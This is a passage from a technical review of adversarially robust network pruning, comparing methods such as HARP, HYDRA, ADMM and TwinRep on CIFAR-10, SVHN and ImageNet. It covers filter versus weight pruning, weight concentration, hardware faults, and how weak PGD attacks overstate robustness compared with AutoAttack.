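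A ResNet adds the output of a shortcut to the output of the layers it skips, channel by channel, so channel pruning must leave the two with the same number of channels. When HARP prunes channels, it copies a shortcut layer's quota from the connected input layer in the same block instead of learning a separate one.

### How much accuracy the coarser choice costs

Ye and colleagues compared the three kinds of ADMM pruning on CIFAR-10. Pruning single weights gave the best clean and robust accuracy, followed by pruning columns, then filters. A column is one position across all the filters of a layer. In the third layer of VGG-16, a column contains 128 weights and a filter contains 576, so removing a column discards fewer useful weights along with the useless ones than removing a filter does.

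Piras and colleagues list robust accuracies under PGD for Ye and colleagues' smallest networks. Removing single weights gave 47 per cent on ResNet-18 and 45 per cent on VGG-16, while removing filters gave 39 and 35 per cent. Piras and colleagues label all four networks 93.75 per cent sparse. If that means one method kept a sixteenth of the weights and the other kept a sixteenth of the filters, the filter-pruned networks had only about a sixteenth as many weights as the weight-pruned ones, and part of the gap comes from this difference in size.

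HYDRA's results are better evidence that having to remove whole filters itself lowers robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 that had about 51 per cent robust accuracy. Removing half its filters reduced this to 34.7 per cent with magnitude pruning and 38.0 per cent with HYDRA, while removing 90 per cent of its single weights reduced it to only 47.7 and 49.5 per cent. The filter-pruned networks were over 11 points less robust even though they kept about a quarter of the weights, more than twice as many as the networks pruned by single weights.

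A filter-pruned network is a narrower dense network, and earlier work on ordinary networks had found that training the narrow network directly worked at least as well as pruning a wider one. Under adversarial training, the failures Ye and colleagues saw on MNIST also occurred on CIFAR-10. A small LeNet trained directly scored 10 per cent, no better than guessing, but pruning wider LeNets to the same width gave 31.3 to 32.4 per cent robust accuracy.

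They also tried giving narrow networks the starting weights of wider ones, as the lottery ticket hypothesis suggests, but this was unreliable. On MNIST, a network of width 2 still failed with starting weights from width 4 or 16, but reached 90.19 per cent accuracy under PGD with those from width 8.

### Channel pruning with HARP

To prune channels, Zhao and Wressnegger gave HARP one importance score per input channel. Each score starts as the sum of the channel's absolute weights, divided by the largest such sum in the layer. HARP's penalty for exceeding the target size counts arithmetic operations instead of weights, and the search starts from the full network.

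Experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 compared HARP, ADMM and HYDRA after channel pruning had reduced the number of operations by factors of 2 to 20. ADMM was about as accurate as HARP up to a factor of 4, but lost more accuracy at 10 and 20. HYDRA was much less accurate at a factor of 2. Uniform pruning reaches a factor of 2 by removing only about 29 per cent of the channels, and a factor of 20 by removing 78 per cent.

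HYDRA's large losses with channels fit the earlier results with Heracles, whose layer fractions rescued a VGG-16 that had collapsed under uniform channel pruning.

Zhao and Wressnegger left ANP-VS out of this comparison because they found a fault in its released code. The code standardises images to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which puts many values outside the range from 0 to 1. It then clips the attacked images to that range, which weakens the attack. With this fault, they got 57.3 per cent robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, close to the 56.2 per cent that Madaan and colleagues published. When they scaled the images correctly, from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was 31.1 per cent and clean accuracy fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. The two networks were compressed by similar amounts, so size doesn't explain the difference, and the published robust accuracy is therefore far too high.

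### What 90 per cent means in the benchmark

Piras and colleagues tested four methods with both kinds of pruning. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network and method | Single weights, 90% | Single weights, 99% | Filters, 50% | Filters, 75% | Filters, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ADMM | 43.68 | 37.21 | 42.68 | 40.79 | 37.30 |
| ResNet-18, HARP | 45.40 | 45.50 | 42.73 | 42.09 | 41.59 |
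| ResNet-18, PwoA | 45.35 | 28.95 | 44.79 | 37.85 | 28.56 |
| ResNet-18, TwinRep | 42.93 | 36.10 | 45.58 | 45.21 | 44.30 |
| VGG-16, ADMM | 39.92 | 31.30 | 39.67 | 37.74 | 31.79 |
| VGG-16, HARP | 42.83 | 42.02 | 40.01 | 39.14 | 35.62 |
| VGG-16, PwoA | 30.49 | 15.43 | 30.15 | 24.91 | 18.39 |
| VGG-16, TwinRep | 41.84 | 38.49 | 43.13 | 42.77 | 42.14 |

At a nominal pruning rate of 90 per cent, removing single weights is better than removing channels for every method except TwinRep. On ResNet-18, the advantage is 3.8 points for HARP, 6.4 for ADMM and 16.8 for PwoA.

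The benchmark doesn't explicitly define the percentage for filter pruning, but it is probably the percentage of filters removed. Piras and colleagues use "parameters" for whatever a method removes, whether single weights or filters, and define sparsity as the fraction of those removed. They also list the smallest filter-pruned networks of Ye and colleagues at 93.75 per cent sparsity, which matches the fraction of filters removed, fifteen in sixteen. The fraction of weights removed would be about 99.6 per cent.

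If the percentage counts filters, a network pruned by 90 per cent should be compared with one that has lost 99 per cent of its single weights. Removing single weights then no longer has an advantage for ADMM, which scores 37.30 per cent with filters and 37.21 with single weights on ResNet-18, and 31.79 and 31.30 on VGG-16. PwoA is also nearly tied on ResNet-18 and does better with filters on VGG-16. Clean accuracy differs by less than a point in all four cases. HARP still does better with single weights, by 3.9 points on ResNet-18 and 6.4 on VGG-16. However, its channel pruning is set to reach a given number of operations, so its networks may differ in size from the others.

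A mask over single weights can reproduce any filter mask, so a perfect search over single weights would do at least as well as filter pruning with the same number of weights. The ties probably come from uniform layer sparsity. At 99 per cent, uniform pruning of single weights leaves 17 weights in the first layer of VGG-16. Removing 90 per cent of the filters leaves six complete filters there, with 162 weights, because the image's three colour channels are not pruned. Filter pruning therefore protects the first layer. HARP's learned quotas already protect it when pruning single weights, which may be why HARP still benefits from choosing weights individually.

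With 90 per cent pruned, TwinRep did better removing filters than single weights, by 1.4 points on ResNet-18 and a negligible 0.3 on VGG-16. Li and colleagues designed a separate version of TwinRep for channels, so both the training and the kind of pruning changed. If that version multiplies each channel by one shared factor, weight decay would shrink whole channels together, and the useless ones would be close to zero before pruning. This would explain why TwinRep loses only 1.3 points between 50 and 90 per cent on ResNet-18. TwinRep also ranks channels across the whole network, while ADMM removes the same fraction from each layer. On SVHN, TwinRep did better removing single weights, with 46.72 per cent on ResNet-18 compared with 45.10 for filters.

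PwoA has the opposite problem. On ResNet-18 with 90 per cent of the filters removed, its clean accuracy is 76.4 per cent, close to HARP's 77.9, but its robust accuracy is 13 points below HARP's. It shows the same weakness when 99 per cent of single weights are removed, probably because it trains the pruned network to imitate the dense network only on clean images. The survey classifies PwoA as a method for removing single weights, so it may not have been designed to remove filters.

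### Why concentrated layers can be easier to attack

Filter pruning does the least damage when a few filters hold most of a layer's weight magnitude, and some methods train networks to have this concentration. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that it also makes a network easier to attack.

They call a list of numbers v compressible if a few of its entries account for nearly all of it. Let v_k be the list with its k largest entries kept and the rest set to zero. The share left out, in some norm q, is:

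$$t = \frac{\|v - v_k\|_q}{\|v\|_q}$$

Compressibility is high when t and k are both small. For neuron compressibility, the list contains the sum of absolute weights in each row of the layer's weight matrix W, where each row is one neuron or filter. For spectral compressibility, it contains the singular values of W, the factors by which the layer stretches inputs in different directions.

The largest row sum, ‖W‖∞, is the most that any output of the layer can move when an attacker moves every input by at most 1. The penalty ε‖w‖₁ in the earlier linear classifier is the same quantity for a single row, times the budget. Here are two small layers with the same overall size:

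| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Weights of neuron 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Largest row sum | 2 | 2.83 |
| Largest output change if inputs move by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.283 |

In the concentrated layer, neuron 2 can go at no cost, but an attacker can move the output of neuron 1 by 41 per cent more. Barsbey and colleagues proved a general limit for a layer with h rows and h columns:

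$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-t}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,t_r}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The k largest rows hold all but a share t of the strength, and β measures how unequal those rows are, with the weakest row's sum equal to 1 − β times the strongest's. Within each row, k_r and t_r similarly describe how much a few weights dominate. The limit rises when fewer rows dominate or when those rows are more unequal. For the two small layers it gives 2 and 4, while the true values are 2 and 2.83, so it exaggerates the effect of concentration.

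For spectral compressibility, a similar formula limits the largest singular value. An attacker who aligns a perturbation with that direction gets the greatest magnification.

To cover a whole network, they multiply the limits for the layers and correct for how well the strongest directions of neighbouring layers line up. The result, L̂, limits how much all the layers before the final classifier can magnify a perturbation. For a task with two classes and the usual logistic loss, the robust loss R then satisfies:

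$$R \le R_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|_1$$

Here C contains the weights of the final classifier. A high upper limit permits a large loss under attack but doesn't prove that one exists. In small digit-recognition networks, the limit was about ten times the actual gap between robust and clean loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

Pruning a filter can't increase the largest row sum, since it only sets a row to zero. But training can concentrate strength before pruning, or build it up in the remaining filters afterwards. Barsbey and colleagues found evidence of both. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that was pruned and then fine-tuned, robust accuracy declined much faster than clean accuracy the more filters they removed, even with adversarial fine-tuning.

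### Experiments on concentration

The clearest numbers come from two pretrained transformers that Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, then attacked with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Penalty strength | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Swin transformer, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 / 38.3 | 88.9 / 38.4 |
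| 0.005 | 92.1 / 36.9 | 88.7 / 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 / 21.9 | 88.0 / 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 / 12.3 | 88.1 / 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 / 11.1 | 87.5 / 8.3 |

On SVHN, the strongest penalty reduced clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 30 points, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would have noticed almost no damage. A weak penalty did little harm on either dataset, so the results don't rule out moderate structured sparsity.

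Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but more compressible networks remained less robust than less compressible ones. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a network trained to be compressible never reached the accuracy that an ordinary adversarially trained network had before pruning, but it kept its accuracy considerably better as pruning became heavier. Concentrating strength in fewer filters therefore makes heavy filter pruning possible but sacrifices some robustness before pruning.

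To check the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues compared 100 attacks on an ordinary network with 100 on a spectrally compressible one. Attacks on the ordinary network used all of the 20 strongest directions, while those on the compressible network used only a few. Concentration also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool the network on many different images. Making all the weights larger weakened robustness to ordinary attacks but didn't increase vulnerability to universal perturbations.

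The overall size of the weights also affects robustness. These experiments mostly held it fixed or used a penalty that ignores it, but an ordinary penalty on whole rows also shrinks the weights. With such a penalty, a ResNet-18 became slightly more robust at first, until the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit of smaller weights.

Sparsity within each row can help, because a smaller k_r lowers the upper bound on the largest row sum. In the experiments, a penalty on single weights partly offset the harm from concentrating strength in a few neurons, but did not offset the harm from spectral concentration. Removing single weights is also risky at extreme sparsity. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, observe that heavily pruned weight matrices tend to become ill-conditioned, so they stretch inputs far more in some directions than in others.

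Successful pruning methods may avoid the problem without aiming to. Barsbey and colleagues measured the largest row sums in ResNet-18 networks pruned with HARP and with grouped kernel pruning, which rearranges and removes groups of small kernels inside the filters. Both gave lower values than simpler baselines, although neither method includes a term for row sums. Adversarial training can't be the whole explanation, because grouped kernel pruning doesn't use it. Because the comparison covers only two methods on one network, it is unclear whether the lower row sums cause the robustness or just accompany it.

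The theory also suggests two changes to filter pruning. One is to remove filters until each layer has lost the same share of its strength, rather than the same number of filters. The other is to penalise differences in size among the largest 5 per cent of filters during training. Together, these changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning.

### Speed, memory and hardware faults

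Claims about speed in this literature are mostly based on counts of operations. Zhao and Wressnegger, for example, report how many fewer operations a channel-pruned network needs, without timing it on a device. A twentyfold reduction in operations usually makes a network less than twenty times faster, because moving data through memory also takes time and narrow layers may leave parts of a processor idle. Piras and colleagues expect removing single weights to give only a limited speed-up on ordinary hardware, though they note that support for sparse networks is growing.

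Removing single weights saves memory more reliably than time. A dense VGG-16 with 15.3 million weights takes 61 megabytes at four bytes per weight. At 99 per cent sparsity, the remaining 153,000 weights take 0.6 megabytes, plus another 0.6 if each weight's position is stored in four bytes. A filter-pruned network with the same number of weights doesn't have to store positions. Storing the weights in fewer bits can shrink either kind of network further. In the HYDRA experiments, storing the pruned network's weights in 8 bits lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even at 99 per cent sparsity.

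Small devices can also develop faults that leave a stored weight stuck at zero. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* simulated such faults in a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST, after magnitude pruning of single weights and adversarial training. Each fault rate is a percentage of the weights left after pruning. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations, under PGD at a budget of 0.3.

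| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% faults | 80% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 60.5 ± 29.5 | 11.3 ± 0.2 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 71.1 ± 10.6 | 11.9 ± 1.1 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 81.1 ± 4.7 | 12.5 ± 2.0 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 79.0 ± 7.4 | 11.4 ± 0.1 |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 54.8 ± 17.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |

Pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance. The networks with 40 and 60 per cent of their weights pruned did best at the middle fault rate, but the runs varied so much that this may be chance. A weight stuck at zero has the same effect as a pruned one, except that faults occur at random and no fine-tuning follows. Pruned networks could adapt to their missing weights during fine-tuning, which is probably why pruning 80 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy by less than two points, while faults in 80 per cent of them made the classifier useless.

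Adversarial training made the networks more sensitive to faults. Without attacks, their accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of ordinarily trained networks, and the difference became clear beyond 20 per cent. The study suggests this is because adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, and faults push it back towards them.

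## Testing pruned networks with strong attacks

A successful attack shows that a network fails on an image, but when an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and weak attacks overestimate it. In tests of pruned networks, this overestimate is often as large as the difference between two pruning methods.

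### How weak attacks overstate robustness

The simplest mistake is to give the attack too few steps. Suppose PGD moves each pixel value by 2/255 per step within a budget of 8/255. The permitted range is 16/255 wide, so a value that starts at one end needs eight steps to reach the other. A seven-step attack can't always cover that distance, and a ten-step attack has few steps left to correct a move in the wrong direction. Step size matters too, because small steps may not reach the best perturbation and large ones can repeatedly overshoot it.

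The attack's loss function also matters. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, but an attacker only needs one wrong class to score higher than the correct one. The Carlini–Wagner loss measures the gap between those two scores directly. Some networks mask their gradients, which leaves PGD no useful direction to follow, but an attack that uses another loss or no gradients may still fool them.

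Zhao and Wressnegger ran several attacks on the same networks, so the differences in each row of the next table come from the attack alone. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, run here with the cross-entropy loss, 50 steps and five restarts. All three networks are dense ResNet-18s. The SVHN figures are balanced accuracies, which give each digit equal weight however often it appears.

| Dataset and training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with Carlini–Wagner loss | APGD | AutoAttack |
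|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 50.05 | 47.95 | 47.78 | 45.30 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 53.72 | 48.53 | 51.59 | 46.39 |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 56.82 | 52.41 | 47.67 | 43.56 |

For the MART network, changing the loss lowers robust accuracy by 5.2 points, while APGD's extra steps, restarts and adaptive step size lower it by only 2.1. For the SVHN network, the loss lowers it by 4.4 points and APGD by 9.2. An attack that fixed only one of PGD's weaknesses would therefore still substantially overestimate robust accuracy on one of these networks, which is the argument for an ensemble like AutoAttack. The choice of attack also affects comparisons between training methods. MART leads standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points under PGD but by only 1.1 under AutoAttack.

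Weak attacks can rank pruning methods incorrectly because they inflate some scores more than others, as these results for a ResNet-18 on SVHN show. All four networks have 99 per cent sparsity and used TRADES.

| Method | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 57.80 | 36.42 |
| BCS-P | 50.66 | 43.20 |
| HYDRA | 49.10 | 40.68 |
| ADMM | 40.92 | 32.95 |

HARP ranks first under PGD, by seven points, but third under AutoAttack, where its accuracy is 21 points lower than under PGD. The accuracy of the dense network that HARP pruned also falls by 15 points, from 57.12 to 42.08 per cent, so much of the weakness was there before pruning.

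### Re-testing ATMC, ADMM and HYDRA

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) re-tested three well-known pruning methods on CIFAR-10 in *Samples on Thin Ice*. They attacked 1,000 test images with an extended version of AutoAttack, which had more attacks and used five restarts for several of them. The "earlier" columns give robust accuracies from the original papers or from the methods' own code.

| Method and network | 90% sparsity, earlier | 90% sparsity, AutoAttack | 95% sparsity, earlier | 95% sparsity, AutoAttack |
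|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.8 | 38.2 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 35.7 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 43.6 | 40.5 | 44.0 | 38.2 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 45.1 |

ATMC's robust accuracy fell by 4.9 to 7.1 points and HYDRA's by 2.4 to 3.6. (The paper lists ATMC's smallest drop as 2.2 points, but its own columns give 4.9.) ADMM's fell sharply on VGG-16 but barely on ResNet-18.

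The apparent gain for ADMM on ResNet-18 is probably an error. The paper gives the AutoAttack score as 44.07 per cent, but a score on 1,000 images has to be a multiple of 0.1 per cent. The figure must come from a different set of images or be a misprint.

Accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points at these levels, so the smaller drops are uncertain. HYDRA's networks had clean accuracy 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the sample than in the earlier results, so the sample was probably a little easier than the full test set, and the true drops for HYDRA may be somewhat larger.

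In all six pairs, the drop was bigger at 95 per cent sparsity than at 90, which might suggest that PGD misses more weaknesses in more heavily pruned networks. Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 results don't support this as a general rule. With standard adversarial training, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was 4.8 points both for the dense ResNet-18 and for the same network after HARP removed 99 per cent of its weights.

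### Which images change sides after pruning

Piras and colleagues also compared each pruned network with its dense original, image by image, on the full CIFAR-10 test set. We can tell that the images were unperturbed because the sizes of the groups add up to the networks' clean accuracies. The table shows the percentage of all test images that each network at 95 per cent sparsity newly got wrong or newly got right.

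| Method and network | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 4.44 | 3.01 | −1.43 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 3.90 | 4.45 | +0.55 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 4.53 | 4.58 | +0.05 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 5.98 | 4.00 | −1.98 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 3.89 | 1.21 | −2.68 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 4.91 | 1.08 | −3.83 |

Most of these changes can't be seen from accuracy alone. After ADMM pruning, the ResNet-18 had almost exactly the same clean accuracy as before, but 9 per cent of the test images had switched between being classified correctly and incorrectly. Fewer images switched with HYDRA, but most of those that did went from correct to incorrect.

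To find out which images these were, Piras and colleagues measured each image's distance from the dense network's decision boundary using the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Like PGD, FMN moves the image along the gradient, but it tightens its perturbation budget whenever the perturbed image is misclassified and loosens it otherwise.

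Images that the pruned networks newly got wrong were mostly close to the boundary. Across the 12 pruned networks, the probability that a random newly wrong image was closer to the boundary than a random image that both the original and pruned networks got right was 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. The probability that a newly correct image was closer than one both networks got wrong was only 0.64 to 0.80. Distance to the boundary therefore predicts which images pruning will harm much better than which it will help.

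The experiment lacks an important control. Two dense networks trained from different random starting weights would probably also disagree mostly about images near the boundary, so the pattern may have little to do with pruning. Comparing the pruned networks with retrained dense ones would show whether pruning contributes to it.

Still, small shifts in the decision boundary could explain some of the robustness lost to pruning. An image is robust at a budget of 8/255 only if it is farther than that from the boundary. If pruning moves the boundary slightly, an image at a distance of 9/255 may end up at 7/255, where an attack within the budget can succeed. Piras and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they suggest weighting training images by their distance from the boundary. MART already does something similar by giving extra weight to low-confidence images.

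### One benchmark for many methods

The later survey and benchmark by Piras and colleagues covers 26 methods, only ten of which had been tested with AutoAttack. (The count is nine in the text but ten in the table, perhaps because RobustBird and FlyingBird come from the same paper.) Most of the others, though not all, appeared after AutoAttack. Three methods were tested against PGD with fewer than ten steps, and the papers on two others didn't state the number. The count of three may be too low, because the table lists DNR as tested with at least ten steps although its main comparison used seven.

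Piras and colleagues found that authors often ran AutoAttack on a few chosen networks and used PGD for the rest, so a paper's other results may be unreliable even if it includes some AutoAttack results.

To compare the methods fairly, Piras and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at three sparsities for single weights and three for filters. They ran AutoAttack on the entire test set at a budget of 8/255. Ten methods had usable code for removing single weights, and four of those also had usable code for removing filters. Each of these 14 combinations of method and pruning type required 12 networks, for a total of 168. The tables have results for 154 of them, because some networks could not learn SVHN. The paper counts 11 usable implementations, but its tables name only ten methods.

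Piras and colleagues had difficulty reproducing published results. Besides the problems with BCS-P and MAD, they couldn't get the code for grouped kernel pruning to work, and the method that searches for robust subnetworks in untrained networks fell about 15 points short of its published results on CIFAR-10. Five methods had no code for SVHN, so Piras and colleagues wrote the extensions themselves and therefore base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. They invite the original developers to submit better networks to the public leaderboard.

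The benchmark standardises the test but not all of the training. The methods that prune after training started from dense networks whose AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 43.5 to 49.5 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 40.3 to 45.1 per cent for VGG-16. The six-point range for ResNet-18 is larger than many of the differences between the pruned networks.

The benchmark controls for training data by leaving out the extra images that HYDRA originally used for CIFAR-10. At 90 per cent sparsity, HYDRA's VGG-16 scored 43.8 per cent in the benchmark and 46.7 per cent in *Samples on Thin Ice*. The published robustness given for the network in *Samples on Thin Ice* matches that of the version trained with extra data.

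### Published PGD results against AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues compared their AutoAttack results with PGD results from the original papers. These are the CIFAR-10 comparisons for removing individual weights, with two subtraction errors in the published differences corrected.

| Method and network | Sparsity in the benchmark | Published, PGD | Benchmark, AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
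| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 90% | 47.00 | 43.68 | 3.32 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 90% | 45.00 | 39.92 | 5.08 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.53 | 44.60 | 2.93 |
| RobustBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.09 | 41.62 | 5.47 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.37 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.10 | 41.47 | 5.63 |
| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
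| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.52 |
| FlyingBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 48.45 | 43.95 | 4.50 |

For filter pruning, the gaps were smaller, from 1.7 to 3.3 points. Piras and colleagues present all these gaps as overestimates of robustness, but the benchmark used retrained networks as well as a different attack, and a retrained network can be better or worse than the original. The sparsities also differ for ADMM, whose published single-weight results are for 93.75 per cent sparsity. Its gaps are probably too small, because the benchmark's networks kept more weights and should have been more robust.

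RobustBird shows how much retraining can matter. On ResNet-18, its published accuracy falls by 1.6 points when sparsity increases from 90 to 95 per cent, but its accuracy in the benchmark rises by 1.3 points. A stronger attack on the same two networks could in principle cause this reversal, but ordinary variation in training is a simpler explanation.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested ADMM, HYDRA and HARP at 99 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10. The same networks scored 4.6 to 6.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD when ResNet-18 was trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES, or VGG-16 with standard adversarial training. With MART, the difference reached 8.8 points. The stronger attack could therefore account for most of the gaps in the table, though it probably accounts for less where the original test used more than ten steps, as FlyingBird's did.

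### Robustness at other budgets

A score at 8/255 describes only one point on a curve. A network's full robustness curve shows its robust accuracy at every budget. PGD and AutoAttack need a separate run for each budget, but a minimum-norm attack such as FMN can provide the whole curve in one run. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network on image i, and 0 if the network already gets the image wrong, then among n images:

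$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i > \varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose two networks each classify five images. The table gives the distances in units of 1/255.

| | Distances | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Network B | 0, 1, 6, 13, 15 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

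At the standard budget the two look the same, but network A is much better against small perturbations and network B against large ones.

FMN can also overstate robustness, because it may miss a smaller perturbation that would fool the network. Piras and colleagues therefore used HO-FMN, a version that tunes the attack's settings for each network. They tuned the settings on 2,048 images and attacked the rest. HYDRA was the only one of the 26 methods whose developers had tested several budgets, using PGD at a few fixed values.

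On CIFAR-10, HARP is the most robust of the three methods at small budgets, FlyingBird usually leads in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA leads at large budgets. HARP's lead at small budgets is partly due to its clean accuracy, the accuracy at zero budget, which is the highest of the three on both networks at all three sparsities. Near 8/255, HARP scores higher than FlyingBird under AutoAttack at 99 per cent sparsity.

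HYDRA's lead at large budgets may come from its training. Its dense networks had lower clean accuracy than HARP's, and the training may have made its pruned networks more resistant to larger perturbations while reducing their clean accuracy. Starting all three methods from the same dense network and using the same robust loss would show how much of the pattern comes from pruning. FlyingBird leads only in a small range around the budget that researchers usually report, so someone choosing a network should test it at the budgets that matter for the application.

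### The same method in different papers

Scores for the same method also vary from paper to paper, even under the same attack. The next table gives AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 99 per cent sparsity. All HARP results here used TRADES, as did the HYDRA results in the first and third columns.

| | Zhao and Wressnegger | Piras and colleagues, benchmark | Piras and colleagues, S2AP |
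|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, dense network | 49.48 | 49.48 | 49.36 |
| HARP, pruned | 45.53 | 45.50 | 42.24 |
| HYDRA, dense network | 49.48 | 46.92 | 49.36 |
| HYDRA, pruned | 41.99 | 38.80 | 36.10 |
| HARP's lead after pruning | 3.54 | 6.70 | 6.14 |

Across the three columns, HARP's score varies by 3.3 points and HYDRA's by 5.9, which is about as much as the gap between the two methods. HARP leads in every column, so the ranking is fairly secure here. But HYDRA's score in the first column is almost the same as HARP's in the third, so a reader who compared only those two scores would see no difference between the methods.

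HYDRA scores lower in the benchmark largely because the dense network was less robust before pruning. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, HYDRA kept 85 per cent of the dense network's robust accuracy. If it had kept the same share in the benchmark, its robust accuracy would have been 39.8 per cent, only one percentage point above the actual result.

The dense network can't explain the lower scores in the S2AP experiments, because it was almost as robust as Zhao and Wressnegger's. The length of the search and of fine-tuning can't explain them either, because it was the same in both. Unfamiliarity with the code is also an unlikely cause, because both of HARP's developers and half of the benchmark's team co-wrote the S2AP paper.

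One possible cause is a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. HYDRA's pruned network had 5.4 points more clean accuracy in the S2AP experiments than in Zhao and Wressnegger's, and HARP's had 2.8 points more. Both gains are about as large as the losses in robust accuracy. However, HARP's network in the benchmark had even higher clean accuracy, 83.1 per cent, without losing any robustness, so a different balance can't be the whole explanation.

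Repeated runs within one paper understate the uncertainty. HARP's standard deviation was 0.16 points in its original tests and 0.13 in the S2AP tests, but the two averages differ by more than 20 times either figure. Repeated runs measure the effect of chance under one set of training choices, and a different team or a later experiment may choose differently.

Results for VGG-16 are more consistent. HARP scored between 41.4 and 42.7 per cent in the three sets of experiments and HYDRA between 33.2 and 35.7, and HARP led by at least six points each time. With ResNet-18 on SVHN, HYDRA beat HARP by 4.3 points in Zhao and Wressnegger's TRADES experiments and by 5.6 in the S2AP experiments, but the two practically tied in the benchmark.

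The search for robust subnetworks in untrained networks has the most variable results. At 90 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, the benchmark gives 14.3 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27.0 per cent for VGG-16. The S2AP experiments gave 34.4 and 13.2 per cent without S2AP's own modification. The order of the two networks is reversed, so neither set of results is a dependable guide to how well the method works.

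At least one published ImageNet score must be wrong. Piras and colleagues list the robust accuracy of the dense ResNet-50 in their S2AP experiments as 36.82 per cent. They took this network from Zhao and Wressnegger, who had measured 32.82 per cent under PGD and 28.79 under AutoAttack, so 36.82 looks like a misprint of the PGD result. Some of the ImageNet results in the S2AP experiments may also come from an attack weaker than AutoAttack, because ordinary HARP at 80 per cent sparsity scored 33.0 per cent, four points above the dense network's AutoAttack score. If the tests with and without S2AP used the same attack, the comparison between them is still informative, but the absolute accuracies need checking.

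## How much robust accuracy survives

The best pruned CIFAR-10 networks keep more than 90 per cent of their robust accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity, and about three-quarters at 99.9 per cent. On ImageNet, HARP keeps 78 per cent of its robust accuracy at 90 per cent sparsity, but only 39 per cent at 99 per cent. All these figures were measured with AutoAttack.

### CIFAR-10 and SVHN up to 99 per cent sparsity

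The table gives the results Piras and colleagues measured in their benchmark for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with retention in brackets. The last three methods have no retention figures because the benchmark lists no dense network for them.

| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 (92%) | 45.69 (92%) | 45.50 (92%) |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 (92%) | 42.45 (90%) | 38.80 (83%) |
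| ADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 (98%) | 42.56 (96%) | 37.21 (84%) |
| MAD | 43.50 | 41.10 (94%) | 38.96 (90%) | 29.26 (67%) |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 (92%) | 41.25 (83%) | 28.95 (59%) |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
| RobustBird | – | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 |
| TwinRep | – | 42.93 | 41.47 | 36.10 |

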